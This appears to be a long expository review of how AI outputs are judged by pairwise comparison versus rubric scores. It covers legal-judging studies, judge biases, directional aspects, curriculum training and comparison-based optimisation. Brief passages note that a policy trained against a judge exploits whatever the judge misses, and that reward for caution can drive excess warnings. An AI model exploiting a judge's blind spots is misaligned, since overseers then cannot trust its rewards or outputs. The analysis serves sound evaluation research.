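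b × σ_o² < σ_c²

The factor b depends on how much the items vary in quality relative to the noise. More data makes both methods more accurate but doesn't change which is better.

The condition has limited practical use because nobody knows b exactly. The bounds in the 2014 paper guarantee that comparing is more reliable only if the scoring noise has at least 80 times the variance of the comparison noise. They guarantee that scoring is more reliable only if the comparison noise has at least 5,000 times the variance of the scoring noise. Most real tasks probably lie between these thresholds, where the theorem doesn't determine which method is more reliable.

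Shah and colleagues therefore checked the prediction on their own data, by repeatedly drawing five people from each group and estimating the true values. For city distances, where comparing had been much less noisy than scoring, the squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For spelling mistakes, where the noise was similar, scores had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons still gave the better ranking on every task tested.

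They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. Developers can't do this for superhuman outputs that have no automatic check, since nobody has the answers. They have to measure the noise on easier work and assume the result holds for the superhuman outputs too.

### A test with practising lawyers

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both comparing and scoring on professional legal work. Its 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One was to redraft a clause in a client's favour, and another was to find the contradictions in a set of trial documents. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

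To find out which method works better, the researchers needed outputs whose order of quality they knew without using either method. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write all the outputs at three levels of intended quality. Its instructions listed six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. All six were set to "excellent" for a third of the outputs, "good" for another third, and "intermediate" for the rest. The model wrote 50 versions at each level for each task, so no result depended on a single text.

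The judges were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| How often one lawyer favoured the output from the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
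| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparing was better than scoring and took less than half the time. Some of the time saved may come from the study's design, because a lawyer who compares three outputs in pairs has already read at least one output in every pair after the first.

Pooling makes the advantage of comparisons look very different on the two accuracy measures. Comparisons lead rubrics by about 13 percentage points on the first measure, while on the second they are almost perfect and rubrics are nearly useless.

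With only three levels, the rank correlation for a task can take just four values unless there are ties. It is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, −0.5 if the top level is ranked last or the bottom level first with the other two in the right order, and −1 if the order is reversed. An average of 0.908 over 30 tasks is roughly what would result if five or six tasks had one neighbouring pair swapped and the rest were perfect.

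Fairly unreliable judges can produce such a result if there are enough of them. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. In the real data, the pooled comparisons put 91% of the pairs of levels in the right order. The 0.908 therefore describes a panel of lawyers, whereas one lawyer comparing two legal documents picked the "wrong" one a third of the time.

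Pooling improved the rubric scores much less, and they put only 57% of the pairs of levels in the right order. Lawyers who apply the same rubric all miss any quality it leaves out, so adding more lawyers cannot correct for the omission. On about three quarters of the criteria, an output from a higher level and one from a lower level earned the same points. The scores weren't bunched near the maximum, so a ceiling doesn't explain the result.

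### What the intended levels leave open

These results depend on the "excellent" outputs being better than the others. Yang and colleagues had a lawyer with over 30 years of experience check that the differences looked realistic, but the levels still reflect only what Claude writes when asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. All six qualities also rise and fall together, whereas a real memo may be deep but imprecise. In a further test using outputs with mixed levels of these qualities, the machine judge GPT-5.4 picked the higher-level output 58% of the time when comparing and 45% of the time when scoring with a rubric, but no lawyers judged these outputs.

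Length is the more serious problem. In the original comparisons, a judge who always picked the longer output would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker outputs to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the rewritten outputs. They preferred the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

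If being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, then about two thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length, and lawyers would have picked the excellent output about 57% of the time if both outputs had been equally long. Some of that share may not be bias, because longer legal work often covers more exceptions, and the rewritten outputs may have improved as they grew. The follow-up also tested only comparisons, so it doesn't show how much of their lead over rubrics would remain if the outputs were equally long.

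The most experienced lawyers agreed least with the intended order. Lawyers with three years of experience or less picked the higher-level output in 75% of their comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in 56%. Both groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers value something the six qualities don't capture, in which case their choices may be better judgements than the intended order.

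The rubrics might be at fault too. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities, but most of those concerned completeness. Better rubrics, perhaps learned from comparisons like those of Lv and colleagues, could narrow the gap. The study shows that comparing beat one set of professionally written rubrics, but not that it beats rubrics in general.

### Agreeing is different from being right

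A method is *reliable* if repeated judgements, or judgements by different people, give the same result. It is *valid* if the result reflects the quality the judgements are meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kilos too high is reliable but not valid. With superhuman outputs, reliability is much easier to measure than validity, because measuring reliability requires only more judges, while measuring validity requires an independent way to know which output is better.

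In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) gathered 101 sets of comparisons from many fields and examined the two usual ways of estimating reliability. For split-halves reliability, researchers divide the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's verdicts, and correlate the two scales. Scale separation reliability uses a single scale to estimate how much of the spread in scores is not due to random error. Both can be high even when every judge has the same bias.

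The rewritten legal outputs show how pooling judgments can reduce accuracy. If the excellent outputs were still better after the others had become longer, one lawyer would be right 43.7% of the time, but the majority of 17 independent lawyers would be right only 30% of the time, and the majority of a larger panel would be right even less often.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) measured both reliability and something closer to validity. They wanted to train a model to vary its approach to personal problems, comforting some people and challenging others. Two machine judges, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, assessed how comforting each reply was and how far it respected the person's agency and the facts. The judges scored each reply separately in one method, and in the other judged how much it differed on each dimension from a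 human-written reply to the same problem.

Across 300 situations with six replies each, the correlation between the two judges was .71 with direct comparison and .36 with separate scores. The Spearman–Brown formula converts these figures into a cost. If single judgements correlate at r, the average of k judgements has a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for k gives the number of judgements needed to reach a chosen reliability:

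k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Reaching a reliability of .8 takes .8 × .29 / (.71 × .2) = 1.6 judgements per reply with comparisons and .8 × .64 / (.36 × .2) = 7.1 with separate scores. Nearly doubling the correlation, from .36 to .71, cuts the number of judgements by more than three quarters.

The formula assumes that the judgements' errors are independent. Seven calls to the same model will repeat many of the same mistakes, so the real number could be higher for both methods.

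Kumar and colleagues also checked the judgements against human rankings of the replies. Comparisons matched the majority 73% of the time, and separate scores matched it 63% to 69% of the time. Comparing therefore improved accuracy much less than it improved agreement. The gain in accuracy also applied only to judgements of the approach a reply took. When the judges assessed how good the advice was, separate scores already correlated at .59 for replies from one model and .78 between models. Whether comparing helps seems to depend on how hard the quality is to place on a scale, which fits the results for city distances and taglines.

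### When comparing strengthens a bias

Putting two outputs side by side draws attention to their most visible difference, which may not be the one that matters. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two sets of pairs that people had already judged. The first set held ordinary answers to ordinary requests, and the second held 319 pairs in which one answer looked impressive but didn't follow the instructions. Machine judges either compared the two answers or scored each one alone.

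| Judge | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Deceptive pairs, comparing | Deceptive pairs, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.7% | 51.6% | 36.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.2% | 61.7% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 67.9% | 54.6% | 77.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 52.3% | 85.9% | 87.8% |

Comparing was more accurate than scoring on the ordinary pairs but less accurate on the deceptive ones. The judges often noticed the flaw in the worse answer without acting on it. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the flaw. Asking GPT-4o mini to analyse each answer separately before comparing them raised its accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it by about three points on the ordinary ones.

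The penalty for comparing was 16 points for the weakest of these judges and 2 points for the strongest. All four are old models, and newer judges may show almost no penalty on such pairs. But deceptive answers that GPT-4o can detect are easy cases, and training a policy against a judge will push it toward whatever that judge still misses.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect. They had a model rewrite the losing answer in each pair to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open-weight judges then changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers, but in only 9% when they scored them separately.

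Some of that robustness comes from scoring's lack of sensitivity to differences between answers. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs that followed their formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges gave both answers the same score between 85% and 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of the comparisons. A tie was correct, so scoring did better. But a judge that gives most answers the same score will also overlook small improvements, which was Christiano's reason for preferring comparisons.

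A judge that must choose between two answers will name a winner even if neither is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave paired answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale, yet still named a winner when they had to compare them. These verdicts often changed when the models repeated the comparison.

Comparing sometimes does better than scoring only because the scores are too high or too low. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested machine reviewers of research papers against human scores. Comparing looked better at first, but the advantage disappeared after recalibration, because the scores had ranked the papers equally well. Recalibrating scores takes less work than collecting comparisons, but it requires some trusted results to calibrate against.

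### Close pairs and different judges

Reliability also depends on which outputs the judges compare. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent judges who each prefer A to B 99% of the time agree 98% of the time. If each prefers A 75% of the time, they agree 62.5% of the time, and if the outputs are equally good, they agree half the time. Low agreement may therefore mean that the judges are poor or just that the outputs in each pair are similar in quality.

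In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked long research reports from six AI systems. Two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of the pairs, although treating ties more leniently raised this to 82.9%. The experts agreed much more on three systems of clearly different quality than on all six. They had different priorities, with one mostly preferring relevant and complete reports and another giving much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

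Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that low agreement on close pairs is a poor reason to reject a judge. Swapping two nearly equal outputs hardly damages a ranking, but swapping a very good one with a very bad one does. In a simulation and on two collections of human-rated texts, a judge's consistency was only weakly related to the accuracy of its rankings. Most of the useful information came from pairs that were far apart in quality.

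That is reassuring for someone who wants to rank a range of systems, but training often requires finer judgments. When a policy produces two answers to the same request, they tend to be similar in quality, and the judge has to notice the small difference that makes one better.

The result of a comparison also depends on who the judges are. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers had judged each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Random mistakes can't easily explain this, since both members of a group would have had to make the same one.

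Unlike Hwang and colleagues, Jha found that the groups disagreed about as often when the models differed greatly in quality as when they were closely matched. This may be because a better model doesn't give a better answer to every question, so the gap between two models is only a rough guide to the gap between two answers.

The experts' and the crowd workers' verdicts nevertheless produced the same ranking of the six models. Jha warns against relying much on this agreement. Switching from one group of judges to the other typically shifted a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were under three points. The ranking stayed the same partly by luck, since Jha puts the chance of a change at 28%. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance is 86%, and with 20 a change is almost certain. Moreover, a reward model learns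 from the verdicts on individual pairs, so a developer who hires crowd workers instead of experts may train it to favour different answers.

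## Aspects that have a direction but no known maximum

Experts and crowd workers asked which of two outputs is "better" can pick opposite winners because each judge decides which qualities count. A narrower question, such as which output is shorter or clearer, leaves judges less to decide. It also suits work above human level, because a judge can answer it without knowing how short or clear such work could become.

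Two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, illustrate this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other researchers at Anthropic, also working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), it proves the same results, and an outside mathematician's checks found no errors. The two proofs tie on correctness, but anyone can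 see that the second is shorter, at less than 1/200 the length of the first.

Nobody knows how short such a proof could be. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese news report, describes how volunteers first tried to shrink the original by automatically deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. This removed only about 8% of the lines, and the result never compiled. Sernau got much further by expanding the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplifying it across what had been separate files, and condensing it again. Some parts also needed entirely new arguments. A programmer outside the company reported having about 70% of a proof in 35,000 lines. At that rate, the full proof would take about 50,000.

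If someone had written a rubric on 24 November that gave full marks for halving the original, a version of 8 million lines and one of 76,000 would have received the same score. Asking which version is shorter would have worked equally well before and after Sernau's discovery.

### What makes an aspect directional

A *directional aspect* is a property that outputs can have more or less of, although nobody knows the maximum or ideal amount. For many pairs of outputs, a judge must be able to say which has more of it, though some pairs may tie. The judge's verdicts must also be transitive, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

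Clarity and originality fit this definition easily. Shortness and freedom from error fit it less obviously, because both have a limit in principle. A shortest proof must exist, and no plan can have fewer than zero errors. But a doctor who finds three errors in one treatment plan and one in another doesn't know how many remain undetected, so can't tell how far either plan is from perfect.

A pass mark, such as "under 100,000 lines", divides outputs into two groups but doesn't order them within each group, so proofs of 76,000 and 50,000 lines would both pass. A numerical scale gives each output a value without reference to any other, which requires a unit or at least a stable sense of what each number means. Length can be measured in lines, but clarity has no unit, and a judge who rates it from 1 to 7 has to decide in advance how clear a 7 is.

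An overall preference takes every quality into account, unlike a judgment of one aspect. A mathematician may agree that one of two proofs is shorter but still prefer the longer one because they want to study the argument.

### Relative attributes in computer vision

Computer vision programs that described images used to treat an attribute as either present or absent, so that a person was smiling or not smiling. In *Relative Attributes*, Parikh and Grauman (2011) objected that many attributes don't fit these two categories. People would probably give inconsistent answers about whether the actor Hugh Laurie is smiling in one of their photographs, but they could agree that he is smiling less than Scarlett Johansson in another and more than Jared Leto in a third. Parikh and Grauman expected a finer scale to cause the same trouble as a yes-or-no label, because "With what strength is he smiling?"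 is harder to agree on than "Is he smiling more than she is?" *Testing using Privileged Information by Adapting Features with Statistical Dependence* (2021) makes the same point about shoes, which have no clear boundary between sporty and non-sporty, although people can easily say which of two is sportier.

Parikh and Grauman trained a separate ranking function for each attribute. It multiplies the measured features x of an image by a set of weights w to give a score, w·x. The training data contain ordered pairs, in which image i shows more of the attribute than image j, and similar pairs, in which both show about the same amount. Training looks for weights that satisfy as many of these conditions as possible:

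w·x_i > w·x_j for every ordered pair

w·x_i = w·x_j for every similar pair

An exact solution would take too much computation, so the program minimises a total penalty for violations. A reward model also turns comparisons into scores, but it gives each output a single overall score, whereas this method gives one score per attribute.

They then tested whether pass marks could also be used to rank images. They trained ordinary classifiers on present-or-absent labels and used the classifier's score as a measure of strength. On new pairs of outdoor scenes, the ranking functions gave the right order 89% of the time and the classifiers 80%. On faces, the figures were 82% and 67%. A classifier only has to separate the two groups, so its training depends on the images nearest the boundary and doesn't enforce an order among the others. A score learned from a pass mark may therefore be a poor guide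 to differences far above that mark, and a superhuman output would lie far above any mark set by human work.

The "right" order in this test was crude. One colleague ranked eight kinds of scene and eight celebrities on each attribute, and Parikh and Grauman applied these rankings to every photograph, so one celebrity counted as smiling more than another in all their pictures. In a separate experiment that avoided this weakness, 18 people read computer-written descriptions and guessed which of three images each one fitted. Their first guess was right 48% of the time when the description compared the image with others, but 34% of the time, barely better than chance, when it listed attributes as present or absent.

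*WhittleSearch* (2015) applied the ranking functions to image search, where people give feedback by asking for more or less of an attribute. A shopper can ask for shinier shoes without saying how shiny, because she will stop when she sees a pair she likes. A training run has no such stopping point unless someone keeps checking whether more of the attribute is still an improvement.

### When more stops being better

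An output that has more of an aspect, such as brevity, is not necessarily better. An empty file is shorter than any proof, but it proves nothing. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, so a developer can safely ask for the shortest version that Lean accepts. There is no such check for a treatment plan. Cutting repetition improves the plan, but cutting further eventually removes something the patient needs.

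Caution is also good only up to a point. A plan with no warnings is dangerous, but one that lists every conceivable symptom as an emergency makes the few that matter hard to find. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan with x warnings is worth 6x − x². Plans with one, two, three, four and five warnings are then worth 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. A judge can correctly prefer two warnings to one without knowing that three is best. But if training turns that verdict into the rule that more warnings are always better, the policy will go past three to four and five. Even a judge who knows that three is best can't settle every pair by direction alone, because two and four warnings are on opposite sides of the peak and equally good.

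The judge therefore needs local knowledge. For a small change, the gain in quality is roughly

s × Δa + t × Δb

where Δa is the increase in the aspect and Δb is the accompanying change in some other quality. The numbers s and t are the value of a little more of each at the present level. The judge has to know whether this sum is positive. That requires knowing which output has more of the aspect, whether more of it still helps at this level, and whether something else has become worse by enough to cancel the benefit. It doesn't require knowing where s will reach zero. But s can change as the policy improves, so a judge has to check the direction again at each new level.

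Developers sometimes try to avoid the problem by including the ideal amount in a criterion's wording. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on health questions with a criterion called "appropriate uncertainty". An answer can't be too appropriate, so more is always better. But the judge must then know how much uncertainty the evidence warrants, which a layperson may be unable to assess. Another of their criteria favours concrete advice over vague suggestions to consult a doctor, which helps to limit caution.

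### When the meaning changes

The meaning of "originality" can change as outputs become more unusual. The more original of two ordinary stories usually has fewer clichés, which most readers can spot. Among very unusual outputs, a senseless idea may be as unlike earlier work as a brilliant one, such as AlphaGo's move 37. A judge also has to know the earlier work, because an idea may be new only to the judge.

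Even "shorter" depends on what is counted. The line counts for the Riemann proofs exclude Lean's standard mathematical library, which both proofs use. ITHome reports that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the original proof, and that the rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established mathematics that the library lacked. If someone added those tools to the library, the proof would lose most of its lines but keep the same reasoning. A judge who counts lines and one who counts new ideas could therefore disagree about which of two proofs is shorter.

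Judges may also understand the same word differently from the start. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models compare each other's answers for traits such as kindness, and noted that what one person calls kind another may call fawning. They therefore replaced the single latent quality of the Bradley–Terry model with several. Each model being judged has a vector v of qualities, each judge has a vector u of weights for those qualities, and the model's strength for that judge is the dot product u·v. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to play 20 historical figures, all with the same written description of kindness, the weights differed most visibly between religious and secular figures.

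For example, suppose kindness has two components, warmth and frankness. Answer A has 3 units of warmth and 1 of frankness, while answer B has 1 unit of warmth and 3 of frankness. A judge who cares only about warmth ranks A higher, and one who cares only about frankness ranks B higher. Both judges rank an answer with 4 units of each above A and B. An aspect can therefore have a clear direction for some pairs even when people disagree about its exact meaning.

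Other pairs have no order. *Just Noticeable Differences* (Yu, 2015) gives the example of sorting photographs of Barack Obama by how serious he looks. Some differences are obvious and others are subtle but perceptible. The rest are too small for anyone to describe consistently, so forcing the photographs into a complete order is meaningless. A judge comparing similar outputs therefore needs to be able to declare a tie.

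### When two aspects conflict

Sernau and his colleagues published two new proofs. One is compact, and the other, at about 300,000 lines, prioritizes readability, with extensive documentation and a guide for human readers. Both are shorter than the original, which Alpöge himself described as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The original is also unclear. ITHome counts more than 175,000 files in it, only one of which contained comments. Each new version is therefore both shorter and clearer than the original, so nobody has to weigh clarity against length to prefer either one to it.

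The choice between the two new versions depends on such a decision. Documentation is of little use to someone who wants to check the proof by computer, but a reader who wants to learn from the proof may gladly accept 224,000 extra lines. Judging shortness and clarity separately exposes this conflict but cannot resolve it, and combining several such verdicts can produce cycles. It was also not yet known whether the version designed to be readable was in fact clearer, because no mathematician had read the new proof in full when ITHome described the two versions.

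### Training on one direction at a time

Motwani and colleagues turned directional aspects into a training method, Rubric Curriculum RL, where RL stands for reinforcement learning. They tested it mainly on short stories. The judge is a copy of the model as it was before training, and it stays frozen while the policy changes. There are no human verdicts and no stronger teacher. The method works as follows:

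1. The policy writes eight stories in response to the same prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair of them on one criterion, such as the coherence of the plot. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other stories that it beats.
3. Training makes stories with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.
4. After 100 steps, a new criterion enters with half the total weight. The older criteria share the other half equally.

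With G stories in a group, the reward of story i on criterion m is

R_m(i) = (number of other stories that i beats on m) / (G − 1)

By step 250, three criteria are in use: fit to the prompt, plot and character, the newest. At that step, the judge might rank a smaller group of four stories A, B, C, D on character; B, C, A, D on plot; and D, B, C, A on fit to the prompt.

| Story | Character (weight ½) | Plot (weight ¼) | Fit to prompt (weight ¼) | Total reward | Difference from average |
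|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| B | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Training raises the probability of Story B the most, although A has the best characters, because B also does well on the older criteria. It makes A slightly more likely too, even though A ranks last on fit to the prompt. The weights settle conflicts between aspects by a rule the developers chose rather than by anything the judge knows.

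The average reward in a group is always 0.5, since every comparison produces one win and one loss. If the judge instead gave all four stories 9 out of 10, every score would equal the average and training would have no signal. Comparisons keep providing a signal as long as the judge can tell the stories apart. But because the average never changes, you can't tell from the reward whether the stories are improving over time.

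Separate criteria also make each verdict more informative. If a judge weighs 13 criteria equally in one overall verdict, a difference in plot changes the total by only a thirteenth of its size. Motwani and colleagues show that, for closely matched stories, such a verdict contains about 1/169 (1/13²) as much information about the plot as a verdict on plot alone. This assumes that the judge can ignore everything else when judging plot, which a judge who favors ornate prose may fail to do.

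Training switches criteria because pushing in any one direction, such as adding warnings, helps only for a while. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. They therefore changed criteria every 100 steps, to move on before the decline. They found the turning point by measuring overall quality separately, not from the judge's verdicts during training. Nobody could rely on such a measurement for superhuman outputs that have no outside check.

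Fit to the prompt came first among the criteria and originality last, so that the policy wouldn't pursue novelty at the expense of coherence. Three random orders did at least as well, so shifting the emphasis from one criterion to another apparently matters more than the order.

### What the training achieved

The main alternative was a static rubric, where a judge scored each story alone on all the criteria at once. The policy trained this way earned almost the maximum reward, but its win rate against the original model fluctuated without consistent improvement and levelled off at around 55% to 65%. Its stories became more repetitive, and some contained non-English fragments, including a string of stray symbols mid-sentence. With the full method, the win rate kept rising for more than 1,000 steps and the stories became less repetitive than the original model's.

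Motwani and colleagues also used the method on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, with 13 medical criteria and a new one every 50 steps. They tested various combinations of its parts:

| Training reward | Win rate against original model, stories | Improvement, all of HealthBench | Improvement, consensus subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, single answers scored | 57.5% | 8.26% | 7.53% |
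| A separate rubric for each question | not reported | 13.52% | 10.52% |
| All criteria at once, answers compared | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Criteria added in turn, single answers scored | 55.7% | 13.40% | 23.87% |
| Criteria added in turn, answers compared | 73.9% | 14.60% | 25.38% |

The consensus subset uses only grading criteria that several medical professionals had validated. For stories, most of the gain on this test came from comparing, and adding the criteria in turn helped only when combined with comparing. For health questions, most of the gain came from adding the criteria in turn, and comparing contributed little. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can check fairly directly whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, whereas a plot has no obvious point at which it becomes coherent.

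The health results should be discounted somewhat because the researchers drew the training criteria partly from HealthBench's grading rubrics, so the policy was trained on qualities much like those in the test. This overlap doesn't explain why the full method beat the static rubric, but the benchmark could miss harm to any quality that is in neither the training criteria nor the rubrics. Using criteria as directions removes the ceiling on a score but doesn't supply missing criteria. People still had to write all 13 in advance, and Motwani and colleagues leave discovering criteria from preferences to future work.

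GPT-5.2 judged the story results in the table, but people agreed with the general finding. Three professionals each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a lead of about 150 Elo points. All three chose the same story in 70.8% of the comparisons, and longer stories had no significant advantage. Their preference was weakest for coherence, at 61.5%. The professionals compared the trained model only with the original, so their verdicts don't show how far it surpassed the static rubric.

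The size of the improvement also depended on the machine judge. On another writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories 69.3% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus chose them 59.2% of the time. When Claude scored the stories one at a time, it gave the trained model a slightly lower average, 40.0 against 40.8 out of 100.

The policy in these experiments was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. Before training, it won 12.1% of comparisons against an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family and 1.8% against a 14-billion-parameter one, neither of which had received this training. Afterwards it won 40.0% and 27.9%. A frozen judge no more capable than the starting policy had thus supported a long period of improvement, but the trained model still lost most of its comparisons with the larger models. Its stories were far from superhuman, so the experiment didn't test whether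 the judge could still recognise the right direction at that level.

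## How comparisons guide optimisation past the judge's own level

Motwani and colleagues' judge was no better at writing than the policy it helped train, yet the policy's stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Similarly, an optician keeps asking a patient which of two lenses is clearer, and the answers lead to a prescription the patient could not have described beforehand.

For AI outputs, the idea rests on four premises:

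1. Each comparison is between neighbouring outputs, such as two versions of a treatment plan that differ in a few details.
2. The judge picks the better output more often than the worse one, and this stays true as the outputs improve.
3. The judge's errors do not consistently favour one kind of change.
4. A path leads from the starting point to much better outputs, and each step along it looks like an improvement.

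If all four conditions hold, many small steps can lead to an output that the judge could not have produced or described. Someone who could not have written the first treatment plan may still see that the second has a clearer dosing schedule and that the third addresses a drug interaction the second omits. After enough such steps, the plan could be better than any doctor's.

### How far a fallible judge can go

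Suppose each comparison moves the policy one step towards the winner. A judge who is right 60% of the time produces 600 steps forward and 400 back in 1,000 comparisons, for a net gain of 200. Luck typically changes that total by about 30 steps either way. At 50% accuracy the expected gain is zero, and at 45% the policy ends up about 100 steps behind where it started.

The third premise is necessary because two judges with the same accuracy can have very different effects. A judge could be right about all 600 pairs that differ in readability and wrong about all 400 that differ in long-term side effects. This judge is also right 60% of the time, but its choices make the plans 600 steps more readable and 400 steps more dangerous.

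A judge who is right more than half the time can still make a plan worse if most of the proposed changes are bad. Some methods keep the current plan, try a random change and accept it if the judge prefers the result. If only one change in ten is an improvement, 1,000 proposals contain 100 good changes and 900 bad ones. A judge who is right 60% of the time accepts 60 of the good changes and 360 of the bad ones. If the changes are equal in size, the plan gets worse, and the judge would have to be right more than 90% of the time to improve it. A majority vote of about 40 independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would reach that level.

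Accuracy also depends on how much the two outputs differ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, small gaps in latent quality leave the judge close to guessing:

| Gap in latent quality | Elo points | How often the better output wins | Judgements needed to tell this from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 191 | 75% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 62.2% | 64 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 52.5% | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 50.25% | 154,000 |

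The last column uses the conventional 95% level. If the judges were only guessing, the share of wins in n judgements would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and 95% of results would fall within 1.96 standard deviations of one half. A true win rate P therefore reaches the edge of that range when

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / (P − 0.5))²

Even then, the test detects a real gap only about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below P as above it. A researcher needs about 3,100 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1.

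Training can still make progress when individual verdicts are unreliable, though. If the versions are always 0.1 apart and each verdict moves the policy by 0.1, then 1,000 verdicts give a net gain of about 50 steps, or 5.0 in latent quality. Under the model, the final output would beat the first one 99.3% of the time, even though the judge was nearly guessing throughout. Luck matters more here, typically raising or lowering the 5.0 gain by about 3.

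Smaller steps are much less efficient because each correct verdict moves the policy less far and the judge's advantage over guessing is also smaller. With a gap of 0.01, both are a tenth as large, so the same 1,000 verdicts yield an expected gain of only 0.05, and a gain of 5.0 would take 100,000 verdicts.

These calculations assume constant accuracy, which is the hardest assumption to justify above human level. If accuracy instead starts at 60% and falls by one percentage point for every 100 steps gained, the policy gains about 180 steps in the first 1,000 comparisons and about 865 in the first 10,000. It can't be expected to get past 1,000 steps, where accuracy reaches 50% and the judge is guessing. The ceiling is where the judge can no longer tell neighbouring outputs apart, which may be far above or only slightly above the level of the outputs it can produce itself.

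### Climbing by comparisons alone

Mathematicians have studied an idealised form of this process, in which a machine has n dials whose settings determine the quality of its output. A *comparison oracle* is a judge who can say which of any two settings is better but reveals nothing else. Zhang and Li (2024) proved in *Comparisons Are All You Need for Optimizing Smooth Functions* that such a judge is enough to find how to adjust the dials to improve the output, provided that quality varies smoothly with the settings.

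The proof starts from the *directional derivative*, which is the slope of the landscape in a chosen direction. The method compares the present setting with one a tiny distance away in that direction. The landscape slopes up if the new setting is better and down if it is worse. This works because the slope of a smooth landscape can't change much over a short distance. The comparison can mislead only if the slope is almost flat, and a shorter step narrows the range of slopes for which this can happen.

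Knowing which way to turn each dial isn't enough, because some dials matter more than others. The method therefore has three stages:

1. It tests each dial separately to find out which way to turn it.
2. It turns one dial the right way and another the wrong way by the same amount. The verdict shows which has the larger effect, and repeating this finds the most important dial.
3. It pits every other dial against the most important one, adjusting the proportions until the two effects balance. If a small turn of the important dial cancels a turn five times as large of another, the second dial matters a fifth as much.

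This method finds the direction of steepest ascent to within an error of δ, using a number of comparisons roughly proportional to n log(n/δ). Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, later reduced this to n log(1/δ) and proved that no method using non-quantum comparisons can do fundamentally better. The comparisons don't reveal how steep the slope is, because doubling the quality of every output would not change any of them.

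Once the direction is known, the method takes a step and repeats the process. If the landscape has no false peaks, one of Zhang and Li's two methods needs about n/ε comparisons to come within ε of the best possible quality, and the other needs about n², ignoring constants and logarithms. If there are many peaks, about n/ε² comparisons are enough to reach a point where the slope is smaller than ε. These numbers grow with n at the same rate as those of the best methods that use exact quality scores.

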